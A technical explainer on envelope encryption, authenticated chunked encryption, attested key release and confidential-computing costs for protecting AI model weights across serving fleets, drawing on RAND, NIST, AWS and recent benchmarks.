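# Envelope encryption and key release for AI model weights in serving fleets

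## What envelope encryption is and how a serving fleet uses it

Envelope encryption protects data with two keys. One key encrypts the data, and a second key encrypts the first. The second key never leaves a guarded system, which releases the first key only under certain conditions. Cloud companies have long used this method for databases, disks and backups. A company that runs a large AI model can use it for the *weight file*, which stores the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

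Serving a model to the public takes many machines. The machines that load the model and answer requests with it form a *serving fleet*, and each one is a *node*. A node has ordinary processors and several *accelerators*, chips such as GPUs or Google's TPUs that do the model's arithmetic. Every node needs the weights, so a company that wants to keep them secret still has to put readable copies on hundreds or thousands of nodes.

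### Why the file is worth stealing and why serving multiplies it

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing, data and engineering. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites figures of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights skips all of that. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Once the thief can run the model, none of the developer's restrictions or monitoring applies. These prices are from 2024, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that the incentive to steal weights grows as models become more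 powerful and more costly to develop.

RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists model theft among the major threats to AI data centres and includes insiders among the possible thieves.

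Serving a model requires copies of its weights on many machines, which are harder to guard than a single copy in a vault. Accelerators have to read the model's parameters at very high speed to produce each piece of output, so the weights must be physically present on the node. Guo and Tomlinson describe the special memory, packaged with the accelerator, that makes this speed possible. One node can serve only a limited number of people at once, so the company adds nodes. It also adds regions so that distant users get quick answers and the service survives the loss of a site. Guo and Tomlinson write that at the scale of the newest data centres, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and each replacement node has to fetch the weights again.

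The files are also big. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 1.56 TB, or about four and a half bits per parameter. Its developer, Moonshot, published those weights, so they are not secret, but a secret model of the same class would take up similar space.

### Two keys and a key service

*Symmetric encryption* uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a file. The usual cipher is AES, with a 256-bit (32-byte) key for sensitive material. Nobody can try all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so an encrypted weight file is useless to a thief who lacks the key. But the serving nodes need the key too, and storing it next to the file defeats the encryption because a thief can take both.

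Envelope encryption encrypts the weight file with one key, then encrypts that key with another. The first is the *data key* (DEK, for data encryption key), and the second is the *wrapping key* (KEK, for key encryption key). Encrypting one key under another is called "wrapping". The wrapping key stays in a *key service* (KMS, for key management service), which holds wrapping keys and controls who may have a data key unwrapped.

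According to AWS's documentation, wrapping keys in its key service exist in readable form only inside hardware security modules, which are dedicated cryptographic appliances, and only for the few milliseconds that an operation takes. Callers refer to a wrapping key by an identifier, and no call returns the key itself. For customers who work in several regions, AWS can copy a wrapping key from a module in one region to a module in another. Some calls do return data keys, because a node needs the data key to decrypt a terabyte of weights.

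Protecting and using a weight file takes seven steps. The company does the first four once per model, and every node does the last three.

1. The company generates a random data key, either on the machine that prepares the model for release or by a call to the key service.
2. The machine encrypts the weight file with the data key.
3. The key service wraps the data key under the wrapping key, and the machine erases its readable copy.
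4. The company stores the encrypted file and the wrapped data key, usually side by side. A thief who copies both still cannot read the weights.
5. A new node fetches both.
6. The node sends the wrapped key to the key service, along with evidence of its identity. If the rules allow the request, the key service unwraps the data key and returns it over an encrypted connection. This step is *key release*.
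7. The node decrypts the weight file with the data key and loads the weights into the memory of its accelerators.

Only the small key passes through the key service. A terabyte is about 31 billion times larger than a 32-byte key, and sending whole weight files through the security modules each time a node started would delay the entire fleet. Because the storage system never has a usable key and the key service never has the weights, an intruder must get into both, or into a node. The company can leave encrypted copies on ordinary storage in every region, even on the nodes' own disks, and focus on deciding whether to release the key to a particular node. It can also log each decision.

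### Trusted execution environments, measurements and attestation

That decision is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. A password or certificate stored on the node can identify it, but an intruder who takes over the node can use them too. Stronger evidence comes from hardware.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware is meant to isolate from the rest of the machine. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, not even the operating system's kernel can read the TEE's memory, and debugging tools do not work inside it, so an administrator cannot watch or alter a program as it runs. A TEE may hold a single process, a container or a whole virtual machine. One that holds a whole virtual machine is called a *confidential virtual machine*. Intel, AMD and AWS offer TEEs for the main processor.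 Accelerators are separate chips, so the protection has to extend to them too, and some, such as Nvidia's H100, have built-in support for it.

A *measurement* is a hash of software or configuration. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short number of fixed length, and a change of a single bit in the input gives a completely different number. A machine can take measurements in a chain while it starts. Each stage hashes the next component before running it, and a security chip folds the result into a running value:

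new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ denotes concatenation. Software that starts later cannot restore an earlier value, so the final value identifies the whole sequence of software, from the low-level boot code to the program that will handle the weights. The value only identifies the software, so a program with a security hole still has a valid measurement.

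An *attestation* is a statement of what software a TEE is running, which the hardware signs with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature to confirm that genuine hardware produced the statement, then compares the measurements in it with those of approved software. A key service can require this check before releasing a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, for example, describe rules under which decryption works only for requests from inside a TEE. The arrangement depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret, because an attacker who obtained it could forge an attestation for any software.

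### Stored, moving and in use

Weights are *stored* while they are on a disk or in a storage service, *moving* while they cross a network, and *in use* while accelerators compute with them. Envelope encryption protects both stored and moving weights, because the file stays encrypted from when the company prepares it until a node decrypts it. Nodes download the same encrypted bytes that are in storage.

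Envelope encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running. Ordinary computation needs their decrypted values, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat full decryption as a requirement of running a model. Some methods, most notably homomorphic encryption, can compute on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), inside which the weights are readable, but in principle only to the program that the company has approved.

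The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code through which developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. It specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security for unreleased parameters in storage and transport, and attested TEEs "as appropriate" for parameters in use. For temporary storage, it says developers should decrypt weights only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This rule applies to the last of the seven steps. If a node decrypts the file onto its local disk and loads the weights from there, it leaves behind a readable copy that survives a restart, and careful handling of the keys up to that point does not protect that copy. The chapter also calls for an internal registry of every device and location that stores model parameters, which in a large fleet would change throughout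 the day.

### RAND's security levels

Much of the vocabulary for weight security comes from the same 2024 RAND study. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attempts |
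| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state institutions in their top-priority operations |

RAND drew up a list of minimum measures for each level after consulting experts, 32 of whom it interviewed. The lists are informed judgements about which measures would stop which attackers, and RAND says they are not a compliance standard.

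At level 2, RAND asks for stored weights to be encrypted with at least 256-bit strength, up from 128-bit at level 1. Using a decryption key must require authentication, and all keys must be kept in a key management system so that none is left in plain text. Weights may be stored only on servers, not on laptops. An ordinary envelope scheme with a key service can meet the encryption and key-storage requirements without special hardware on the nodes.

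The level 2 storage rule does not protect weights in a node's memory. RAND lists confidential computing, meaning computation inside attested TEEs, only at level 4, where the keys must also be inside the TEE. Level 2 also does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company can therefore follow the rule fully while every node in its fleet holds weights that an administrator could read.

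The European code instead names a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in an individual machine, as the place to store the keys. This differs somewhat from a central key service, because a key already on the node does not need to be released each time the node uses it.

RAND's Level 3 calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve each deliberate copying of the full weights, for example to a new data centre, and to set the number of copies in advance. In a serving fleet, nobody can do that by hand for every machine that replaces a broken one. In practice, people would have to approve a policy that the key service then applies to each node.

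### An invented fleet

A hypothetical company serves a model with a 1 TB weight file from 2,000 nodes in four regions and replaces 10% of the nodes each day. It uses one data key for the model, so every node that starts up receives the same 32-byte key.

The file size is, if anything, modest. It is smaller than Kimi K3's, and RAND noted in 2024 that some leading models had already reached a terabyte. The replacement rate is an assumption that combines hardware faults, software updates and the machines that a company adds and drops as demand changes. A real fleet's rate could be much lower.

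On an ordinary day, 200 new nodes download a total of 200 TB of encrypted weights, and the key service releases a total of 6.4 kilobytes of data keys to them. After thirty days, 6,000 replacements have joined the original 2,000 nodes, so 8,000 nodes have held the data key at some point, and 6,000 of them are no longer in service. An attacker who extracted the key from any one of the 8,000 could decrypt every encrypted copy of the file in all four regions, however well the key service protected the wrapping key.

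How much protection the company gets depends on where on a node decryption happens and what else on the machine can read the weights at that point. It also depends on what the company gives up if nodes keep the data key so that they can restart without another request to the key service. Finally, it depends on what revoking the access of a node, an employee or a software version achieves against someone who already has the key or the weights.

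## Encrypting a weight file: cryptographic limits and measured speed

Every node has to decrypt the weight file, so the choice of format affects how quickly a node can start and whether it can detect tampering. The evidence for comparing formats comes from security proofs and benchmarks. A proof puts an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success, assuming that AES scrambles its input as well as cryptographers believe and that the user follows certain rules. This limit applies to any file on any machine, but it does not hold if the key is stolen. A benchmark times particular software on particular hardware, so it shows that a speed is possible there, but a slow result may only mean that the program is inefficient.

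### How AES-GCM works

AES by itself turns one 16-byte block into another. Galois/Counter Mode, or AES-GCM, extends it to long data and also detects changes, a combination called *authenticated encryption*. NIST's *Special Publication 800-38D* has been the standard for it since 2007. Besides the plaintext P, encryption takes three inputs:

- the secret key K, which here is the data key;
- a *nonce* N, usually 96 bits long, which need not be secret but must never repeat under the same key;
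- *associated data* A, which stays readable but which nobody can alter unnoticed.

The output is a ciphertext C of the same length as the plaintext, and a *tag* T of up to 16 bytes. For the i-th block of plaintext, with a 96-bit nonce:

C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ i+1)

T = GHASH_H(A, C) ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ 1)

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which flips a bit wherever the other input has a 1. AES encrypts a running counter rather than the weights themselves, and the results form a *keystream* that hides the plaintext when XORed with it. GHASH condenses the associated data, the ciphertext and their lengths into one block. It starts from zero and, for each 16-byte block X, XORs X into the running value and multiplies the result by H in a finite field of 2¹²⁸ elements. H is an all-zero block encrypted under K.

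To decrypt, a node recomputes the tag from the bytes it received. If the tags differ, the function returns an error and no plaintext.

The scheme depends heavily on using a different nonce for each piece encrypted under the same key, which NIST considers almost as important as keeping the key secret. Two pieces encrypted with the same key and nonce have the same keystream, so XORing their ciphertexts cancels it and leaves P ⊕ P′, the XOR of the plaintexts. In *TESSERA*, a proposed decryption design for small devices, Naskar (2026) points out that this is bad for neural networks because their weights often include many zeros, and wherever one piece is zero, the attacker reads the other directly. Reusing a nonce also probably reveals H, which lets the attacker forge tags.

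### The size limits, and NIST's unfinished revision

The counter is 32 bits long. One value is used for the tag and another goes unused, so a single encryption can cover at most 2³² − 2 blocks, or 68,719,476,704 bytes, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. A longer message would reuse counter values and repeat keystream. A 1 TB weight file therefore needs at least 15 separate encryptions, and a file the size of Kimi K3 needs 23.

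The other limit is on the number of encryptions per key. If software picks 96-bit nonces at random, the chance of a repeat after n encryptions is about n²/2⁹⁷. NIST requires this chance to be at most 2⁻³² and caps random-nonce use at 2³² encryptions per key (about 4.3 billion), where the formula gives 2⁻³³. The cap does not apply to software that builds its 96-bit nonces from a device number and a counter, because those nonces cannot repeat until the counter runs out.

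AWS also limits the total data encrypted under one key, because AES never gives the same output for two different counter values, and over enough blocks an attacker could notice that no outputs repeat. AWS keeps the attacker's advantage below 2⁻³². For 1 TB, the usual formula (the number of blocks squared, divided by 2¹²⁹) gives an advantage of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, far below that limit.

The 2007 limits still apply, although NIST plans to revise them. NIST (2024) announced a revision that would drop tags shorter than 96 bits. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that workshop participants considered the 2³² cap a significant problem, and proposed either a cipher with larger blocks or an approved way to derive a fresh key for each nonce. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) sketched a larger variant, wGCM, with 192-bit nonces and perhaps 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key. When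 this second call appeared in June 2026, NIST had not yet published draft text.

### A terabyte in 4 MiB chunks

Fifteen pieces would satisfy the standard but be awkward to use. A node should not use any part of a piece before checking its tag, so it would have to hold up to 64 GiB of unverified data. Smaller chunks let the node verify and load the file incrementally, process chunks in parallel, and re-download only those that are damaged.

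A 1 TB file splits into 238,419 chunks of 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes). Each chunk adds a 16-byte tag, and a random nonce would add another 12 bytes.

| Chunk size | Chunks in 1 TB | Space for tags | Chance of any random-nonce repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 244 million | 3.9 GB | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 4 MiB | 238,419 | 3.8 MB | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 1 GiB | 932 | 15 KB | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |

NIST's ceiling of 2⁻³² is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even the smallest chunks are safe. With 4 MiB chunks, the company could encrypt the whole file 18,000 times under one key before reaching the cap. The cap concerns NIST's workshop participants, but it hardly matters for weight files because it mainly affects systems that perform billions of small encryptions, such as key services. AWS's key service avoids it by deriving a separate key for each encryption from the main key and a random 128-bit value.

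Using the chunk number as the nonce is simpler. It needs no extra storage and rules out nonce collisions within a file, but each version of the model needs a new data key. Otherwise, chunk 7 of the old version and chunk 7 of the new one would share a keystream. This could also happen if an engineer corrected some weights after a failed encryption job and reran the job with the old key.

### Keeping the chunks in order

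Each tag protects only its own chunk. Someone who can write to the storage system, but has no key, could exchange two chunks along with their nonces and tags, and each would still pass its check. The node would then load a scrambled model. Associated data prevents this, because the company can tie each chunk to its place in the file:

| Change to the stored file | Associated data that exposes it |
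|---|---|
| Two chunks exchanged | Chunk number |
| End of the file cut off | Total number of chunks |
| Chunk taken from another file | Model and file identifier |
| Chunk taken from an older release | Version number |

The loading program has to set these values to what it expects. If it reads them from the stored file, an attacker can move them along with the chunk. AWS's encryption library takes a similar approach. It cuts data into frames (4 KB by default), uses the frame counter as the nonce and gives each frame its own associated data.

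A complete copy of an old release passes all these checks if the node is checking for the old version number. The node therefore has to get the current version number from a source the attacker cannot modify, such as a signed release list. An attacker might also restore the old wrapped key, and the key service's rules have to cover that case.

A valid tag also does not prove that the data came from the company rather than one of its nodes, because anyone who can check a tag can make one. An attacker with write access to storage and the data key from one of the invented fleet's 8,000 past and present nodes could replace part of the model, and every other node would accept the result. To prevent this, the company can sign a list of cryptographic hashes of the chunks with a private key that the nodes do not have. Signing the tags would not be enough because, as NIST notes, GHASH is not a cryptographic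 hash on its own, and someone who knows the data key can find a different ciphertext with the same tag.

### Key commitment

AES-GCM does not guarantee that a ciphertext with a valid tag decrypts properly under only one key. Someone who knows two keys can construct a single chunk that passes authentication under both. Each key gives an equation for the tag, and the two tags must match. Because GHASH uses only XOR and multiplication by known values, the forger can choose all the ciphertext blocks except one and then solve for the remaining one.

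The same stored bytes would then decrypt to different contents depending on the key. A block that is meaningful under one key decrypts to noise under the other, so a forger would also need a file layout in which neither model uses the other's blocks. If that worked, an auditor with one key could inspect a harmless model while the fleet used the other key to run something else.

A *key-committing* scheme closes this gap. It stores a value computed from the data key by a one-way function. Before decrypting anything, a node recomputes the value from the key it receives and checks that the two match. AWS's library does this by default. The attacker must know both keys and prepare the file, so the risk is small for a company that generates its own random key and encrypts its own model. The risk is greater when a company loads encrypted models from outsiders. The check adds only 32 bytes per file,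 so there is little reason to leave it out.

### One key for the model, each file or each tensor

Developers usually split a large model into several files, each containing many *tensors*, or arrays of weights. The company could use one data key for the whole model or a separate key for each file or tensor.

| | Per model | Per file | Per tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data keys for a 1 TB model | 1 | 200, with 5 GB files | Hundreds or thousands |
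| Weights exposed by one leaked data key | All | One file | One tensor |
| Smallest part the company can release to a node | The whole model | A file | A tensor |

Using more keys does not make loading faster, because a node can decrypt chunks in any order and on many processor cores at once even if they all share a key. Chunk size also affects partial loading. Many servers split each large tensor among their accelerators. If a tensor has only one tag, a program that needs one-eighth of the tensor must still read all of it to check the tag, so eight programs working separately would do eight times the decryption.

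Extra keys can limit the damage from a break-in. Some fleets split a model across several nodes, each of which runs only some of the layers and needs only the keys for its own files. This limits the damage only if the key service releases those keys separately, which requires more requests. If it wraps hundreds of tensor keys under one master key and gives every node that master key, an attacker who takes over one node gets the whole model.

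For an ordinary fleet where every node loads all the weights, one key per model version with small chunks seems sufficient. Separate keys make sense for parts with different owners or users, such as a customer's fine-tuned additions to a shared model.

### CryptoTensors

In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) built and tested a format that encrypts each tensor with its own key. It extends Safetensors, a widely used format for publishing models. A Safetensors file begins with a readable header listing every tensor's name, shape, data type and position, followed by the raw numbers. A program can read the header and then fetch only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would prevent this, so CryptoTensors encrypts the numbers and leaves the header readable.

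Each tensor gets its own random data key and nonce, and a master key wraps all the data keys. The encrypted tensors take up exactly as much space as before, so their positions in the file do not change. The additions all go into the header, in four fields:

- where to find the master key and the key for checking the signature;
- each tensor's nonce, tag and wrapped data key;
- an access policy, with one part for the loading program to check and another for the key service;
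- a digital signature over the header.

To load a model, the program checks the signature and the local part of the policy. If the master key is on a remote service, the program sends that service the header and measurements of its machine. The service verifies the header, applies its part of the policy and returns the master key. The program then decrypts each tensor on first use and keeps the decrypted copy in memory.

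The signed header contains the tags, so someone without the keys cannot swap or truncate tensors. However, the program finds the key for verifying the signature through a reference in that same header. It must check that key against something outside the file, such as a trusted certificate, or an attacker could rewrite the header and sign it with their own key.

Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete file but no keys. They trust the key service and don't address how to protect it or distribute keys. The design therefore protects files in storage and in transit, but not the weights on a node that an attacker controls. Such an attacker could also skip the local policy check, which runs on the same node.

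The tests used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on a server with 512 GB of memory and a hard disk. Each benchmark used AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, and the reported results are averages of 20 runs. Transformers and vLLM are widely used programs for running models, and PyTorch and NumPy are libraries for handling tensors.

| Operation | 0.6B, plain | 0.6B, encrypted | 32B, plain | 32B, encrypted |
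|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write file from PyTorch | 2.1 s | 3.4 s | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Read all tensors into PyTorch | 0.06 s | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 95.3 s |
| Read all tensors into NumPy | 0.9 s | 2.0 s | 41.4 s | 95.0 s |
| Load model in Transformers | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| Load model in vLLM | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

Once a model was in memory, vLLM's output speed with encryption stayed within 3% of normal. File size also barely changed, growing by about 0.25 KB for each of the 32-billion-parameter model's 707 tensors. Loading slowed much more. The paper reports an average slowdown of about eight times in vLLM, but the load times it lists for the six models show slowdowns of between 6 and 20 times, with an average of 13.

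AES decryption accounts for little of the time spent loading an encrypted tensor. Zhu and colleagues took 0.41 seconds to read a tensor of about 300 MiB into PyTorch. Decryption took 0.055 seconds of that, copying the encrypted data took 0.19, and converting the result into a Python object took 0.17. Decryption alone ran at about 5.6 GB/s, but the whole process ran at only about 0.76 GB/s. The prototype also needed roughly three times the usual peak memory to read tensors into PyTorch. The team plans to remove the redundant copies, which should recover much of the lost time.

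The plain PyTorch result also makes encryption seem slower than it is. PyTorch read a file of about 65 GB in 1.6 seconds, or about 40 GB/s. That is more than a hundred times what a hard disk can deliver, so the server must already have had the file in memory. On a node that fetches its weights over a network, some of the decryption would overlap with the download, so it would add less to the loading time.

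CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of a model's tensors. With a random tenth of them encrypted, writing the file took only about 5% longer than with no encryption. The paper suggests encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, but its experiment measured time and memory, not how much an attacker could do with the unencrypted tensors. It therefore doesn't show that encrypting a tenth of a model's tensors protects the model.

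### Tessera and decryption inside the chip

Tessera moves decryption to a circuit between main memory and the accelerator. Naskar designed it for phones, cars and similar *edge devices*, where the main processor and the accelerator share memory. The weights stay encrypted in that shared memory, and the circuit decrypts them 64 bytes at a time as they move into the accelerator's own small memory.

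The circuit computes the keystream from the memory address while it waits for the data, and then needs only a quick XOR. On the three platforms that Naskar tested, software took 4 to 17 nanoseconds to produce the keystream for 64 bytes, while a memory access took 39 to 72 nanoseconds. Naskar projects from these times that the circuit would decrypt at 22.1 GB/s on the fastest platform, about 98% of the memory's speed. A circuit that waited for the data before starting AES would fall to 72% of the memory's speed on the slowest platform.

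Nobody has built the chip, so 22.1 GB/s is a calculation from measurements of other hardware. The calculation leaves out some delays in real memory systems, and Naskar describes the modelled speeds as upper bounds. The published formula is also incomplete because it gives only one counter value for each 64-byte line. AES produces 16 bytes of keystream from each value, so a working design would need four values per line.

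Tessera uses one key per model and only the counter mode of GCM, without authentication tags. An attacker who can write to memory could therefore flip chosen bits of the weights without detection, which Naskar calls the most important gap to close. Adding tags would require more computation. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs* (2026) reports that authenticated encryption of astronomical data was 1.72 to 4.89 times slower than encryption without tags.

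A data-centre accelerator also reads its memory far faster than an edge chip. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured about 3,150 GB/s on an Nvidia B300, more than 140 times Tessera's projected rate. The design might scale, but Naskar's numbers are not enough to tell whether it does.

### The separate cost of confidential mode

A node that uses a TEE encrypts the weights a second time to move them to the GPU. The CPU first decrypts the file with the data key inside a confidential virtual machine. The GPU cannot read that protected memory, so Nvidia's driver encrypts the weights with a temporary session key and puts them in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into its own memory. This transfer encryption happens even if the file on disk was never encrypted, and it adds to any time spent decrypting the file.

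Yin and Wang found that confidential mode slowed copying to a B300 GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s. The slowdown came mainly from copies within one *context* (a program's working session on the GPU) running one at a time, each taking around 330 microseconds to set up. Several processes together reached 34.2 GB/s. AES was not the main limit, since turning off the processor's widest encryption instructions reduced speed by only 3.4%.

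Software that makes many small copies slows down the most. The standard loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in confidential mode. At 11.3 GB/s, 287 seconds is enough to copy more than 3 TB, many times the size of that model, so bandwidth cannot explain the delay. A loader that spread the work over a pool of contexts took 8.4 seconds, but a node that has just started must first create the pool, which takes 5.2 seconds for eight workers. These were mostly single runs, but a 34-fold difference is too large to be noise.

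Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a similar copying speed of about 10 GB/s on a B200. Elsewhere they report 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without confidential mode, and do not explain why this is lower than the 10 GB/s result. One processor core could encrypt at 13.9 GB/s, but each GPU's connection used only one core at a time, so extra threads did not speed up copying.

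Confidential mode slowed running the model much less than loading it. Asad and Grunseid found that, with well-configured software, it reduced output by about 1 to 3%. Some studies don't measure loading. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), for example, measures only the steady serving of one model at a time.

Confidential mode can reduce throughput substantially when a GPU loads models often. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), one H100 switched repeatedly between three models of 16 to 27 GB and handled 45 to 70% more requests without confidential mode. The difference came from loading, since the GPU processed requests at the same speed in both modes once a model was loaded. A fleet that loads one model and keeps it for days would lose far less throughput.

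### What this means for a node's start-up time

These rates give rough times for the 1 TB file in the invented fleet, assuming a network link of 100 gigabits per second and eight GPUs per node, each loading an eighth of the weights at its full single-GPU speed.

| Step | Rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Download | 12.5 GB/s | 80 s |
| File decryption on one core, at Asad and Grunseid's AES speed | 13.9 GB/s | 72 s |
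| File decryption and copying in the CryptoTensors prototype | 0.76 GB/s | 22 min |
| Copying to eight GPUs, ordinary mode | 8 × 51.6 GB/s | 2.4 s |
| Copying to eight GPUs, confidential mode | 8 × 10 GB/s | 12.5 s |

Decryption can overlap with other work. *FlexServe* (2026), a system for phones, decrypts one layer of a model while it computes with the previous one. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this overlap raised computation time from 2.8 to 3.3 seconds, and reading from storage remained the bottleneck. A server could likewise decrypt each chunk as it arrives and finish decrypting soon after the download ends, particularly if it uses several cores.

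The time encryption adds is therefore a poor reason to leave a weight file unprotected. At the invented fleet's replacement rate, a node serves for about ten days on average, so even the prototype's 22 minutes would be only 0.15% of that time. Slow loading matters more when demand jumps or the company has to restart many nodes at once.

No benchmark here covers such a restart. All ran on individual machines, and none timed the full sequence from power-on to the first answer. Asad and Grunseid explicitly exclude attestation and the start-up of the confidential virtual machine, and Martínez Ibarra and colleagues exclude the AI software's start-up time. None of the benchmarks measured how long a key service takes to answer thousands of nodes at once. If all 2,000 nodes downloaded the file at the assumed speed, the storage systems would need to supply 25 TB per second. Nodes that still had the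 encrypted file on their own disks could skip the download, but they would still need the key.

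## How a node proves that it may have the key

Before the key service unwraps a data key, it must distinguish a legitimate node from an intruder's program. It can rely on the identity attached to the request, or it can require hardware evidence of which software sent the request.

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from design documents and security reviews. If a reviewer finds a vulnerability in a protocol, every system built the same way has it too. The finding does not show how many companies have built such systems, or whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability.

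### Release by identity

In a cloud, a machine's identity is usually a *role*, a named set of permissions that an administrator attaches to the machine. Programs on the machine get short-lived credentials for the role and use them to sign their requests. The company writes a *key policy*, a list of rules attached to a wrapping key, to let the serving nodes' role unwrap data keys.

This works on any hardware and takes a few lines of configuration, but the role belongs to the whole machine. The program that serves the model, a monitoring tool, an administrator's command line and a piece of malware can all use the same credentials to get the key. An intruder may also be able to copy the credentials and use them from another computer until they expire.

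An extra key request from a hijacked node would be hard to spot in the key service's log. The hypothetical fleet makes 200 legitimate requests a day under one role, and the extra one would look like a restart.

According to AWS, its key service answers an ordinary request for a new data key by sending a plaintext copy over an encrypted connection, so whoever opened the connection can read the key. If the request includes an attestation, the service encrypts that copy so that only the attested program can read it.

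### The attested exchange

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such an exchange for model weights. The program that will handle the weights runs inside a TEE and reaches the network only through other programs on the same machine. The design assumes that an attacker may control those programs. The exchange uses *public-key encryption*, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

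1. The program in the TEE generates a temporary key pair, with public key pk and private key sk.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains both the measurements m and pk.
3. The program opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the attestation and the wrapped data key.
4. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares m with its policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key and encrypts it with pk.
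5. The program decrypts the reply with sk, which has never left the TEE.

In symbols:

attestation = Sign_hardware(m, pk)

reply = Encrypt_pk(data key)

The signature has to cover pk as well as the measurements. If the program sent pk separately, an attacker on the host could forward the genuine attestation with their own public key and decrypt the data key sent in reply. When one signature covers both, any change to pk makes the attestation invalid. An attacker can still copy the attestation, but they can't decrypt the reply without sk.

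All of this assumes that nobody can forge an attestation. Even a genuine attestation identifies the software but not the machine's owner. An attacker could run the company's approved program in their own laboratory, where physical attacks are easier, and the hardware would produce a valid attestation. A good policy therefore checks identity as well. The sample policy in AWS's *Prepare Amazon KMS for attestation* releases a key only to a machine that has a particular role and presents the expected measurements.

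AWS first offered attested release for *Nitro Enclaves*, which are isolated environments for sensitive data. In September 2025 it extended the method to whole virtual machines. Before then, customers could configure a machine to lock out their own administrators, but they could not verify that a running machine had that configuration (AWS, 2025).

### Splitting the check between several services

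Other services can do some of the checking for the key service. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), gives an example with an encrypted model in a confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud. An Intel service verifies the hardware's evidence and issues a signed token containing the program's public key. The program sends the token to a *key broker*, which compares the measurements with its own list and then requests the data key from the key service. The broker encrypts the data key for the program and sends it the result.

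The broker and the key service each apply their own policy, so a mistake in one does not necessarily release the key. The policies can require a specific version of the code, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware.

However, the broker handles the data key unencrypted. In the sample configuration, it identifies itself to the key service with a certificate, so the key's release again depends on identity, this time the broker's. An intruder who took over the broker could request keys in its name unless the key service's policy required more than the certificate.

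The demonstration also takes shortcuts that would be dangerous in production. It turns off the check of the broker's certificate and stores the broker's administrator password in the model program's settings file. Bartock and colleagues warn against storing secrets this way and say they did it to keep the demonstration simple. A company that copied the settings unchanged would give every node the administrator password to the broker that is supposed to check that node.

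Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an exploratory project, not a supported product, in which both the model's owner and the customer verify the TEE. The owner does so before releasing the key to the weights, and the customer does so before sending private data. The same attestation can therefore serve both sides, though the customer's check does not protect the weights.

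### What an attacker on the host can change

The most detailed public review of such an exchange is *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, which the security company Trail of Bits published in August 2026. It considers an attacker who controls the machine around the enclave. A *passive* attacker can watch traffic and change stored files, while an *active* attacker can also alter messages to and from the key service.

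AWS's key service accepts an attestation for up to five minutes and doesn't tie it to a particular request. The attestation format has fields that could do this, but the key service ignores them. An attacker who sees an attestation can therefore attach it to their own requests during those five minutes. They cannot read the replies, but they can save them and later send them to the enclave in response to a different request. For example, a node that asks for the data key for this month's model might receive the one for last month's.

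An active attacker can go further and make the node load a model of their choice. The enclave's public key is not secret, so the attacker can use it to encrypt a data key of their own and pass the result off as the key service's reply. If they also replace the weight file with one encrypted under that data key, the node will load it.

The program inside the enclave can defend against the active attacks by opening the encrypted connection itself and accepting only a certificate that chains to one built into its measured software. The host still relays the traffic, but it cannot read it or alter it undetected. Trail of Bits considers the active attacks basically unsolvable without such a connection. The signed list of chunk hashes from the previous section would also catch the substituted model, if the key for checking the signature is part of the measured software.

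Even this connection probably ends outside AWS's hardware security modules. Trail of Bits thinks the reply to the enclave is probably also encrypted outside these modules, so an AWS insider could in theory read or alter it.

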